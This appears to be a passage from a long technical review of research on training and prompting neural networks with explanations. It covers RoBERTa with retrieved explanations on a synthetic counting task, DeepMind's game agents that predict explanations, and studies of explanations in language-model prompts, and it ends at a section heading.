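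p(e | x) ∝ exp(f(e) · f(x)).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so an explanation gets more weight the more its list resembles the input's. The classifier then reads the input with each of the k highest-ranked explanations, and the system adds up the weighted predictions:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) · p(e | x).

Suppose two explanations have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.4 with the second. The system's overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Moving weight to the first explanation would raise this probability and lower the loss, so the retriever can learn from the labels alone which explanations are useful.

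The classifier usually received several explanations joined into one text. It was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model similar to BERT. The retriever was Sentence-RoBERTa, which other researchers had trained to produce similar lists of numbers for sentences with similar meanings.

### The counting task

With real text, it is hard to know what an explanation adds to the information a language model already has, so Hase and Bansal invented a task in which they controlled this. Each input is a sequence of 20 numbers. One begins with 962 and 1, and its other 18 numbers are two 80s, one 40, seven 17s, two 27s and six numbers that don't affect the answer, such as 34 and 99.

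The explanation for this sequence is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). Finding the label takes three steps:

1. **Look up the pairs.** The first number in the sequence, 962, is the index. It points to two pairs of numbers, 80 and 40, and 17 and 27.
2. **Choose a pair.** The second number, 1, is the indicator. It selects 80 and 40. An indicator of 2 would select 17 and 27.
3. **Count.** There are more 80s than 40s, so the label is 1. Otherwise it would be 0.

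The other pair is a distraction. Here it happens to give the same answer because there are more 17s than 27s, but the two pairs agree only half the time in the standard version of the data.

Hase and Bansal's training set has 5,000 sequences and 500 indexes, and they treat each index as a separate task. The ten sequences with the same index share one explanation, so leaving out a sequence's own copy removes no information. The explanation also doesn't reveal the label, because it applies to sequences with label 1 and label 0. The test set has 50,000 new sequences with the same 500 indexes.

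### What the explanations were worth

A network could solve this task without explanations by memorising which pairs belong to each index. With only a few indexes, RoBERTa did as well from labels alone as when it received the four numbers with each sequence. With 500 indexes it scored about 62%, where guessing would give 50%:

| Training sequences | Explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | About 62% |
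| 50,000 | None | 87.1% |
| 5,000 | Looked up by an untrained retriever | About 91% |
| 5,000 | Looked up by a trained retriever | About 98% |

The "untrained" retriever is Sentence-RoBERTa without further training on this task. The trained retriever did as well as an ideal one that always found explanations with the right index. Five hundred distinct explanations helped more than 45,000 extra labelled sequences.

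The explanations mostly made existing information easier to use. The same four numbers recur in the ten sequences with index 962, so a person could probably work out the pairs by carefully comparing those sequences and their labels. More generally, Hase and Bansal point out that the retriever chooses explanations using only the input, so a network could in principle learn to infer the same information from the input directly. Learning to look up an explanation can still be much easier.

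The system also worked with imperfect explanations. In one version, Hase and Bansal shifted each of the four numbers at random by up to 2, so that 80 might appear as 78 or 82. Accuracy stayed above 90%. In another, they split each explanation into two parts, such as (80, 0, 17, 0) and (0, 40, 0, 27), so the classifier had to combine them. It scored about 98% with ideal retrieval, but 6 to 8 points less with a trained retriever.

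These results are good evidence that the classifier used the explanations, since nothing else brought it close to 98%. To test this directly, one could swap 80 and 40 in the explanations it reads and check whether its answer changes.

### What the lookup depended on

When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, not far above guessing. The explanations still began with 962, but the sequences no longer contained a matching number.

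They also tested the system on indexes that had not appeared in training, so no stored explanation was exactly right. Looking up explanations raised accuracy by 7.6 points over using labels alone when similar indexes had similar pairs, and by 4.3 points when they matched pairs to indexes at random. With random matching, an explanation for one index should give no information about the pair for another, so part of the 7.6-point gain may have had some other cause.

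The retriever learns from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier learns from the explanations that the retriever finds. Training both worked only when the retriever stayed fixed for the first few passes through the data, while the classifier learned to use the retrieved explanations. The retriever also had to be reasonably good to begin with. Adding random noise to its weights could make learning impossible, and starting from ordinary RoBERTa instead of Sentence-RoBERTa was about as bad as starting from random weights.

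### When explanations failed to pick the right feature

One use for explanations is to direct a network to the feature that determines the label and away from a shortcut. In the counting task, the pair that the indicator selects determines the label, and the other pair can serve as the shortcut. Hase and Bansal trained one set of networks on sequences in which the two pairs agreed half the time, and another set on sequences in which the pairs always agreed, like x₁ and x₂ in the two-feature example. They tested both sets on the same sequences, in which the pairs agreed half the time.

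They also compared the full explanations with shorter ones containing only the correct pair, such as (80, 40) for the sequence above. An ideal retriever supplied the explanations, so poor retrieval could not have caused any failure.

| Explanation | Pairs agree half the time in training | Pairs always agree in training |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | Above 99% | About 75% |
| Correct pair only | About 75% | About 75% |

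Hase and Bansal think the networks that scored 75% probably answered 1 whenever *either* pair had more of its first number than of its second. In half of the test sequences the pairs agree, and this strategy is always right. In the other half, one pair points to 1 and the other to 0. The strategy then always answers 1, which is correct only half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

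A network that always used the first pair, or picked a pair at random, would earn the same score, because it would also be right whenever the pairs agreed and half the time when they did not. The score therefore suggests that the networks had found useful numbers to count but had not learned which pair mattered, though it does not identify their strategy. The "either pair" strategy is a less natural account of the networks that received only the correct pair, because they would have had to find the other pair themselves.

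If the pairs always agree in training, all these strategies fit the labels perfectly. The full explanation contains both pairs, so a network also has to learn that an indicator of 1 selects the first pair, which it could not learn from this training data. The explanations still raised accuracy above that of a network without them, apparently by helping it find the pairs. When the pairs agreed often but not always, the full explanations worked well, so the sequences in which the pairs disagreed were enough for the network to learn how to use the indicator.

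The failure of the shorter explanations is more surprising. A person who was given "80, 40" as the reason for a label might well guess that those were the numbers to count. But for RoBERTa, as Hase and Bansal point out, they were just two more numbers at the end of a sequence, set apart only by a separator. When the pairs disagreed half the time, the network could in principle have learned from the labels what the extra numbers were for, but 5,000 sequences were not enough. In a related test, adding 5 to every number in the full explanations made them hard to use with little training data, but the network learned to adjust for the shift when it had more, so the shorter explanations may also have needed more data.

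An explanation that a network reads as input has no effect on its answers until the network has learned how to use it. The gradient penalty avoids this problem because the programmer decides in advance how marking a feature as irrelevant changes the loss, so the network does not have to learn what the mark means.

### No clear gain on real text

Hase and Bansal then tried the method on e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED. For SemEval and TACRED they used 203 and 169 of the explanations that Wang and colleagues had collected for NExT. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the ranges after the differences are 95% confidence intervals:

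| Dataset | Training examples | Labels only | With retrieved explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83 | 85.04 | +0.21 ± 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.52 | 86.03 | +0.51 ± 0.98 |
| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.90 | 87.55 | −0.35 ± 0.92 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21 | 75.73 | +0.52 ± 2.29 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
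| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24 | 84.51 | +0.28 ± 0.81 |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.51 | 86.14 | +0.63 ± 0.78 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29 | 88.59 | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

Every interval includes zero. The average difference is about +0.3 points, so the explanations may have helped slightly, but far less than on the counting task, where the gain was 36 points. Increasing the number of labeled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.3 points without any explanations.

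Hase and Bansal also failed to reproduce the gains that Zhou and colleagues had reported. They tested the simpler version of that system, which does not train a network to write explanations. It scored 87.99% on TACRED and 76.46% on SemEval, slightly below RoBERTa trained only on labels. Zhou and colleagues had found gains of only 0.7 and 1.9 points with this version, using BERT instead of RoBERTa and measuring F1 instead of accuracy. Effects that small are close to the margins of error in the table, so the new tests cast doubt on the original gains but do not disprove them.

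The explanations themselves suggest why they might not help. One from e-SNLI reads "Not all babies are blonde." RoBERTa had probably already learned this fact, which is relevant to few other pairs of sentences. Another, from TACRED, justifies the label "spouse" by the phrase "'s husband" appearing between two names at most five words apart. A network can probably learn to link that phrase to the label from the labelled examples alone.

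### Six conditions for success

From these results, Hase and Bansal drew up six conditions for this method to work:

| Condition | Evidence from the counting task |
|---|---|
| The explanation helps the network infer useful information that it could not infer as well from the input alone | With 500 indexes, explanations raised accuracy from about 62% to 98%; with very few indexes, they were unnecessary |
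| An easily computed feature links inputs to explanations | Without the index, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7% |
| Explanations of some examples are relevant to others | On new indexes, the gain was 7.6 points when similar indexes had similar pairs, and 4.3 when they did not |
| The classifier can interpret the explanations, or learn to | Full explanations failed when the pairs always agreed in training; shorter ones failed in both cases |
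| The classifier is good enough before the retriever's training starts | Training both from the start failed |
| The retriever is good enough before the classifier's training starts | Learning could fail when the retriever started with noisy weights or as ordinary RoBERTa |

All six have some experimental support, of varying strength. The evidence for the linking feature and the two training conditions is direct, because Hase and Bansal changed one thing and learning failed. The evidence on relevance is weaker, since explanations for unrelated indexes also appeared to help. The evidence on interpretation is indirect, because they inferred from test accuracy what the networks had failed to learn.

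They only conjecture that these conditions explain the results on real text. They suggest that each of the three datasets fails at least one condition, but they did not test which, and they left developing a diagnostic method to future work. They also don't say how good a retriever or classifier has to be to count as "good enough", so the conditions are hard to check in advance.

### Newer language models

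RoBERTa had little chance of interpreting a bare pair of numbers as a reason, which limits what the experiments reveal about newer models. Hase and Bansal expected explanations to add less as language models store more knowledge, but to become more useful on some tasks as models get better at interpreting text.

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) ran a test similar to the one with pairs that always agree. They gave people and language models two labelled sentences that fitted two different rules. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" contains both an animal and an outdoor location. An instruction then stated which feature determined the label. People followed it almost perfectly, and OpenAI's largest models trained with human feedback came close. Models of similar size without that training did poorly, as did smaller models with it. Some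 language models can therefore use a stated reason to choose between features when the examples leave the choice open, which RoBERTa had failed to do. However, an instruction that defines the whole task is easier to use than a retrieved explanation of a single example.

Tamkin and colleagues also found that models without human-feedback training improved greatly on new ambiguous tasks after extra training on ambiguous examples. Extra training on unambiguous examples did not have this effect. This fits the view that a network has to learn to interpret explanations before it can benefit from them.

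Finding a relevant explanation is still difficult. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, stored users' feedback on errors in plans for everyday goals, such as baking a cake. Feedback improved the repair of errors by up to 30 points, but looking up feedback on similar past errors improved results on new examples by at most 7 points. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) describes a similar memory for GPT-3, whose accuracy rose as the memory grew, without retraining. In *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the explanations the system chose with random ones lowered F1 by about 13% on one dataset and 8% on another.

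Current models also don't reliably use what they look up. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding a product on a shopping site. These agents could look up full records of past successes, short lessons drawn from past attempts, or both. On most tasks, replacing the records with irrelevant ones sharply reduced the success rate. Corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant text or strings of symbols, usually made little difference. The pattern held for recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

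One system stored only lessons. Removing them lowered its success rate on web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols barely changed it, so the lessons' content cannot explain much of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why the lessons had little influence: many were too vague, the models gave more weight to the latest steps of the current task, and some tasks required only knowledge the models already had. The first and third reasons correspond to two of the conditions above, that explanations be relevant and that they add information.

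The agents did follow some of the lessons. Some failed tasks that they could do without any lessons, because they followed advice that did not fit the page they were on. Unlike the explanations in the earlier experiments, the lessons were written by language models and give general advice on how to act instead of reasons for a particular label.

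## Game-playing agents trained to predict explanations

The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied read their lessons while they worked. An agent can also learn by predicting explanations during training and then work without them. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in simple game worlds in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, and got much stronger results than most text classifiers trained to predict explanations.

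The agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, much as the robots in the EBNN experiments did. At each step, an agent receives a picture of the room it is in and chooses an action, but nobody tells it which action is correct. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. A reward is only a number, so it can carry very little information. If an agent picks up a red striped triangle and gets no reward, it cannot tell whether the colour, the stripes or the shape was wrong. An explanation of why a choice was right or wrong can supply this information.

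### Finding the odd one out

Each room contains four objects, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the one that is unique in some respect. In the two-dimensional version, the objects vary in colour, shape, texture and position. In the three-dimensional version, they vary in size instead of shape.

Suppose one object is green and the other three are purple. The four objects' other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. An agent that looked at only three objects might see a single triangle and take it for the odd one out, so the agent has to compare all four. This is harder in three dimensions, where the agent sees only part of the room at a time and has to remember the rest.

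During training, a program writes two kinds of explanation. When the agent is close to an object, a property explanation lists the object's features, such as "red", "striped", "triangle" and "in the corner". After the agent chooses an object, a reward explanation gives the reason for the result, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the choice was wrong, the reward explanation lists the features the object shares with others. A property explanation does not answer a why-question by itself, but Lampinen and colleagues count it as an explanation because it mentions only features that can matter to the task.

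The agent's network processes each image and passes the result to a memory, which feeds several outputs. One chooses the action, another estimates future reward, and an extra one predicts the explanation word by word. As in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, the loss adds a weighted term for the explanation to the term for the main task. The weight was 0.033 in the main odd-one-out tasks. Training on errors in the predicted explanation adjusts the memory and the image network, which the action output also uses. After training, the agent does not need the explanation output.

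This loss does not require the action to agree with the explanation, a weakness that explanations also had as targets in text classification. Here, however, training with explanations greatly improved accuracy. In two dimensions, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them (five seeds each). In three dimensions, where guessing would give 25%, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5% (three seeds each). The standard deviation across seeds was at most 2.2 percentage points, so these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

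In two dimensions, agents without explanations solved the rooms where position mattered and some where colour did, but made little progress on the harder features, shape and texture. When Lampinen and colleagues used only rooms where shape or texture mattered, agents without explanations did learn something about these features, so the easier features had apparently hindered learning of the harder ones. When only position and colour mattered, explanations did not speed up learning. These last two comparisons used only two seeds each.

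### Colour, shape and texture all at once

Another experiment resembles the two-feature example. In every training room, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, and the other three were identical in these features. An agent could therefore earn every reward by following any one feature. The test was shifted because its rooms separated the features. One object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had nothing unique.

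Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents without explanations and others with explanations that mentioned only one feature. The rewards were the same for all of them. The table shows how often the agents chose the object that was unique in each respect, with three seeds per condition:

| Feature | Without explanations | With explanations that mentioned only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
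| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

This is better evidence than a random-explanation control can give, because all three sets of explanations were meaningful, and changing the feature they described changed the feature the agents followed. Regularisation cannot easily account for that, since it would not be expected to favour texture in one group and shape in another.

The agents therefore relied on the reason given in training, in that their choices depended on the feature it named. The sentences the agents produced did not affect those choices, because the action output does not receive them.

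### Why predicting could break the tie

In the counting task, reading an explanation that contained only the correct pair of numbers did not help a network choose between two pairs that always agreed. One difference is that a network can ignore an explanation it reads without increasing its loss, provided it gets the labels right some other way, whereas an agent that has to predict "uniquely red" is penalised for every wrong word, however many rewards it earns.

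But learning to predict explanations does not guarantee that a network will rely on the explained feature. Suppose the two-feature network had a second output whose target was the explained feature, x₁. Since the two features are always equal in training, the network could predict x₁ perfectly by copying x₂, so training would still not favor x₁ over x₂.

The agents' training rooms were different in a way that Lampinen and colleagues mention only in a footnote. The object with the unique colour always had the unique shape too, but colours and shapes appeared in new combinations. The odd one out might be a red triangle in one room, a red circle in the next and a blue triangle in a third. The network has to use colour to predict "red" for the first two and "blue" for the third, because an object's shape does not determine its colour.

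Once the memory represents colour clearly, the action output can easily learn to use it. This account fits the order of learning in the basic two-dimensional task, where the agents became good at predicting explanations well before they became good at choosing objects. But that does not prove that this happened in the rooms where all three features coincided. A direct test would be to make every red object a triangle and every blue one a circle, then check whether explanations about colour still led the agents to favour colour over shape.

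The counting task also used many different numbers, so variety alone did not resolve the ambiguity there. Hase and Bansal did not train the network to output the correct pair, which would have been the closest equivalent to what the agents did. The two experiments also used different networks and amounts of training, so they are not a controlled comparison of predicting explanations with reading them.

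### Experiments with a magic wand

In the hardest task, the agent had to find out which single feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the correct choice. This feature stayed the same for all four trials of an episode. In the first three trials, the agent had a "magic wand" that could change one feature of one object, and a correct choice earned a reward of 1. In the fourth, the wand did not work, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, and a correct choice earned 10.

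No object was unique at the start of the first three trials, so the agent had to make one unique. At the easy level, all the objects were alike. The agent could turn one red, choose it, and learn from the reward whether colour counted. At the hard level, two objects shared each feature. With two red objects and two blue ones, the agent had to turn a red one blue and then choose the other red one, which was now unique.

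With four seeds per condition, agents trained with explanations succeeded in 96.9% of the easy episodes and 90.5% of the hard ones. Agents trained without explanations succeeded in about 24% of each, no better than guessing.

The reward explanations in this task also named the feature that counted in the episode. The agents never received these explanations as input, so they could not read the answer from them. To predict them, the agents had to remember what they had changed and whether the change had earned a reward, which they also needed to know in the final trial. This may be why reward explanations alone produced some learning at the hard level, while property explanations alone produced none. The agents needed both kinds to learn the task fully in the available time.

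### Random sentences and rebuilt images

Lampinen and colleagues tested two altered kinds of explanation, with three seeds each. The first kind consisted of random sentences that might describe any room. The second consisted of sentences that were true of the current room but unrelated to what the agent was doing, so the agent might stand next to one object and have to predict a sentence about another.

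| Explanations | Basic two-dimensional task | Magic-wand tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About the agent's own situation and choices | Learned | Learned |
| True of the room but unrelated to the agent's behaviour | Learned, but much more slowly | Not learned |
| Random | No better than none | Not learned |

The result for random sentences counts against regularisation as the cause, but it is not conclusive because random sentences are unpredictable. The network can learn only how common each word is, and after that the extra output provides little useful training signal for the rest of the network. The second kind has the same problem to a lesser extent, since the agent could not know which object the next sentence would be about. Some of the harm may have come from this uncertainty rather than from the lack of connection to the agent's behaviour.

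A fairer comparison with explanations would use a predictable target that does not single out what matters. Reconstructing the image from the network's internal state does this, and it provides far more information than a short sentence. All the agents in the main two-dimensional experiment had this extra task, including those that reached only 61.9%. Removing it made little difference with or without explanations, though that comparison had only two seeds.

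The researchers also tried teaching the features through practice. In half of the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. This did not help it find the odd one out. This result and the one with rebuilt images suggest that extra training and general knowledge of the objects were not enough, and that the agents benefited from targets that picked out the relevant features when they mattered.

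### Predicting compared with reading

When Lampinen and colleagues gave agents explanations as inputs instead of targets, the agents did no better than those given no explanations. Using explanations as both inputs and targets was worse than using them only as targets, probably because the agent could copy the sentence without working it out. Each version with explanations as inputs was run with three seeds. The comparisons used the basic task, so they do not show whether reading explanations could have led agents to favour one of colour, shape and texture when all three fit equally well.

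Earlier work on images had also favoured prediction. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, trained networks to recognise new categories from a few pictures. During training, the networks also predicted descriptions of the categories, and the researchers discarded this output afterwards. This raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.3% on artificial images of shapes and from 58.0% to 61.2% on photographs of birds. A rival design generated a description of each new category and classified images by comparing them with the description. It scored 66.6% on shapes but only 54.0% on birds, where its descriptions sometimes contained factual errors.

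Mu and colleagues also shuffled the descriptions between tasks, which hurt performance on shapes. On birds, the network still did no worse than one trained without descriptions, so the evidence that the descriptions' content mattered is weaker there.

Prediction does not always win, however. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained robots to imitate demonstrations, with text about each situation such as a plan, the next subtask and the positions of objects. They compared several ways of using this text on simulated tasks. Except for the filler, the robots did not use any of it after training:

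| Training | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Predict the text first, then learn the actions | +5.4% |
| Read the text while learning the actions | +2.9% |
| Predict the text and learn the actions at the same time, as separate tasks | +1.9% |
| Read meaningless filler instead of the text | −3.8% |

The third method most resembles Lampinen and colleagues' extra output, and it helped less than reading. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learned the text and the actions with largely separate weights, so by the time it had learned useful features from the text, its actions already depended on other features. If so, the order of learning matters, which fits the finding that the game-playing agents learned to predict explanations before they mastered the task.

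The best method that needed no text after training combined predicting and reading. The network learned to write the text and then choose an action based on it, but some training examples left the text out. It succeeded on 89.4% of the standard tasks, close to the 90.8% for a robot that wrote out its reasoning before every action. On a more varied set of real-world tasks, writing out the reasoning still gave the best results but ran at about a third of the speed. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes a related method for robots that trains an extra output to match a numerical summary of the reasoning instead of its words. This output can also be removed after training.

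### Explanations written by a program

Explanations were unusually easy to supply in the game worlds because a program had access to every feature of every object and could generate a correct sentence whenever the agent needed one. If people wrote the explanations instead, they would have to annotate a very large number of episodes and would make mistakes.

The sentences also followed fixed templates, and the agents started with no knowledge of language, so "red" was to them only one of a set of codes to predict. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the relevant features in some other form would probably work as well. Their experiments therefore show that a well-chosen prediction target helps, but do not show that ordinary language itself does.

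Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar extra output on 60 grid-world tasks, with ten seeds per task. Their agents had to predict a description of their position, the goal, the next subgoal, what they were carrying and whether their last action had helped. The extra output improved results on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on about 40% of the hard ones. It made little difference on the easiest tasks, which agents could solve without it, or on the hardest, which agents could not solve with or without it.

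This supports the general method but does not replicate the odd-one-out experiments. Nasir and colleagues did not try random text. On two tasks they examined closely, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did badly, while agents that predicted only their position and the effect of their last action did well. Tracking their position seems to have helped these agents more than learning their goal.

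### Learning from recorded behaviour

The same DeepMind group later repeated the experiment with coinciding features in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), but trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert program instead of learning by trial and error. With three seeds per condition, agents that also predicted explanations again followed the feature those explanations mentioned. In the magic-wand tasks, agents learned much better with explanations than without. The effect therefore does not depend on learning from rewards.

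Language models also learn from records of what others have done, because their basic training is to predict the next word of existing text. Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, without training it further. They used a written version of the wand task with three objects. They gave the model four worked examples in which only two of the three features, such as colour and shape, mattered. It then had to play a game in which the third feature mattered.

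In some versions, the examples included an explanation after each trial and a line of reasoning before the final choice, and Chinchilla wrote its own during the test. With both explanations and reasoning, it could usually work out that the new feature mattered. It could not do this without either, though it had some success with the two features in the examples. Explanations or reasoning alone also helped, but less reliably. Each condition used three prompts, each chosen as the best of ten on practice games.

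The choice of examples mattered too. The expert in the examples normally tested colour, shape and texture in that order, even after finding the answer. When the expert instead stopped as soon as it found the answer, none of the examples showed it testing texture, so Chinchilla did much worse if texture was the new feature.

Chinchilla's weights did not change during these tests, so its success is not evidence that training a model to predict explanations helps. It read the explanations in the examples, wrote its own, and then read those before choosing. By the final trial, it might already have written that the game rewarded a unique shape, and then it only had to find the object with that shape. To test whether Chinchilla relied on what it had written, someone could change "shape" to "colour" in that sentence and see whether it chose a different object.

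## Explanations placed in a language model's prompt

Chinchilla learned the wand game through in-context learning, which means it learned from worked examples in its prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. The weights stay fixed, so the model keeps nothing from the examples once the next prompt arrives, and no loss penalises it for ignoring an explanation. But a language model has already learned to interpret ordinary sentences, whereas RoBERTa had to learn from scratch how to interpret the bare numbers in the counting task. If an example from the two-feature problem includes the explanation "the label copies the first number", a capable model can apply it at once.

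### Before the answer or after it

An explanation in the prompt can follow an example's answer ("Contradiction, because a race track is not usually in someone's yard") or come before it, as worked reasoning leading to it. These are the same two orders that researchers tried on e-SNLI. A model tends to write its own answer and explanation in the same order as its examples. The explanations in the examples can affect the model's answer even when its own explanation comes too late to do so.

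Explanations in a prompt can improve a model's answers for several reasons. The model may use their content, such as a fact or a method. It may copy their format, which can matter if a program marks the answers and expects a certain form. It may also benefit from extra computation, because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so writing out steps lets it do more before it answers. Placing the explanations after the answers rules out this last cause.

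### Early results

In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind put explanations after the answers. They tested models with 1 billion to 280 billion weights on 40 difficult tasks, and only the largest model benefited. For that model, real explanations also did better than explanations with their words scrambled, true statements that explained nothing, and explanations swapped between examples. These controls kept much of the vocabulary or form of the real explanations, so the result is good evidence that the content mattered.

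Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two positions on three datasets, with 250 test questions each. One consisted of invented stories in which a typical question was who hangs out with a student. The model had to combine "Danielle is a student" with "Mary hangs out with Danielle". Another had questions that required facts from two paragraphs, mixed with misleading ones. The last was e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with human explanations. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of prompt without explanations:

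| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after | Paragraphs, before | Paragraphs, after | e-SNLI, before | e-SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −10.9 | −0.3 | +2.9 | −6.4 | −4.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-3 | −2.4 | +1.8 | +5.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | +5.4 |
| InstructGPT | +3.7 | −1.2 | +5.0 | −1.7 | −15.0 | +2.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 | +9.1 | +4.7 | −0.5 | +6.5 | +0.3 |

Results varied by several points with the choice of examples, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of these OpenAI and Meta models, benefited clearly. It gained 9.1 points on the stories when explanations came after the answer. Because the model answered before explaining, this gain cannot come from extra written steps, so the explanations in the examples must have helped through their content or format.

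Ye and Durrett also checked whether the models' own explanations were factual, meaning that they matched the text, and consistent, meaning that they supported the answer. On the stories, when InstructGPT explained its answers afterwards, 95% of its explanations were consistent but only 52% were factual. When it wrote the explanation first, 73% were factual but only 65% were consistent. Writing the explanation first allows a model to base its answer on it, but the model does not always do so. In an example from the paragraph questions, InstructGPT correctly wrote that one man was born in 1835 and another in 1808, then named the first as the older.

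### Worked reasoning with invalid steps

If a model learns how to reason from worked examples, bad reasoning in the examples should make its performance much worse. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this with text-davinci-002 on 800 grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same answer, 39.

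| Reasoning in the examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but about the right problem | 39.5% |
| Valid steps with their parts in the wrong order | 23.1% |
| About a different problem | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues point out that prompts with invalid reasoning reached more than 80% of the accuracy that valid reasoning gave. Accuracy without reasoning was 15.4%, and invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain over that baseline. The nine-point gap between valid and invalid reasoning is too large to be chance in a test of this size, so validity did matter, but less than one would expect.

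The model did not copy the faulty logic. When it got the right answer, its steps were nearly always valid. It could probably already solve such problems, and the examples mainly led it to write out its steps. But it did copy other properties of the examples. When the reasoning in the examples was about a different problem, 15 of the 20 solutions the researchers inspected were irrelevant to the question. These examples also used different numbers, so the one about Leah ended with the wrong answer, 21. Some of the damage may have come from wrong answers rather than irrelevant reasoning.

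*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar pattern on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. Examples with illogical reasoning worked almost as well as examples with valid reasoning, and better than examples with only answers.

These results do not show that extra computation is enough by itself, because even the invalid examples led the model to write relevant steps of its own. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites more direct evidence from several studies in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately, much as in the *Beyond Semantics* experiments. Extra text can also hurt performance. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) suggests that reasoning written before the answer separates the answer from the examples and makes the examples harder to learn from. Moving the same reasoning to the start of the prompt, ahead of the examples, substantially improved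 performance, so its position must account for the difference.

### Explanations from people, the model itself and other models

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) compared sources of explanations on six sets of 168 to 310 questions each. Three sets came from e-SNLI, GSM8K and ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions. The other three involved detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", and judging what caused an event.

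Each prompt contained six examples, chosen from questions that the model had got wrong without any examples. The explanations came from people, from the model being tested, or from GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, two OpenAI models. All the writers knew the correct answers. Human explanations existed only for ECQA and e-SNLI. The table gives average accuracy over four models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, with five runs of each:

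| Task | No examples, with reasoning | Examples only | Human explanations | The model's own | By GPT-4o-mini | By o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 75.6% | 79.1% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| e-SNLI | 59.1% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Sarcasm | 75.2% | 58.7% | – | 55.6% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Logical expressions | 80.6% | 67.1% | – | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causes | 64.8% | 61.9% | – | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
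| GSM8K | 80.9% | 72.4% | – | 69.0% | 76.8% | 76.5% |

Human explanations changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on e-SNLI and lowered it by 1.8 points on ECQA. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Explanations written by the two OpenAI models raised accuracy by more than 20 points on sarcasm and logical expressions, but no human explanations were available for those tasks.

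The comparison on e-SNLI is also flawed, because Dhaini and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini not to hint at the label, whereas most human explanations in e-SNLI reveal it. A model that imitates the human explanations may write one that makes the label easy to infer, which could partly explain why the human explanations did better there. The low average for o3-mini's explanations is mostly due to Llama 70B and Mistral, which scored 30 and 21 points lower with those explanations than with examples alone.

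Only part of the large gains on sarcasm and logical expressions comes from the content of the explanations. When the examples give an explanation before the answer, the model also writes an explanation first, whereas it answers directly when they give only answers. Models that had to think step by step without any examples (the first column of results) scored more than 13 points higher on both tasks than models given answer-only examples. On GSM8K, they scored higher than with any other method. This column is therefore often the fairer baseline for explanations written by other models, which gain between 5 and 11 points over it on sarcasm and logical expressions.

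### Swapping the explanations

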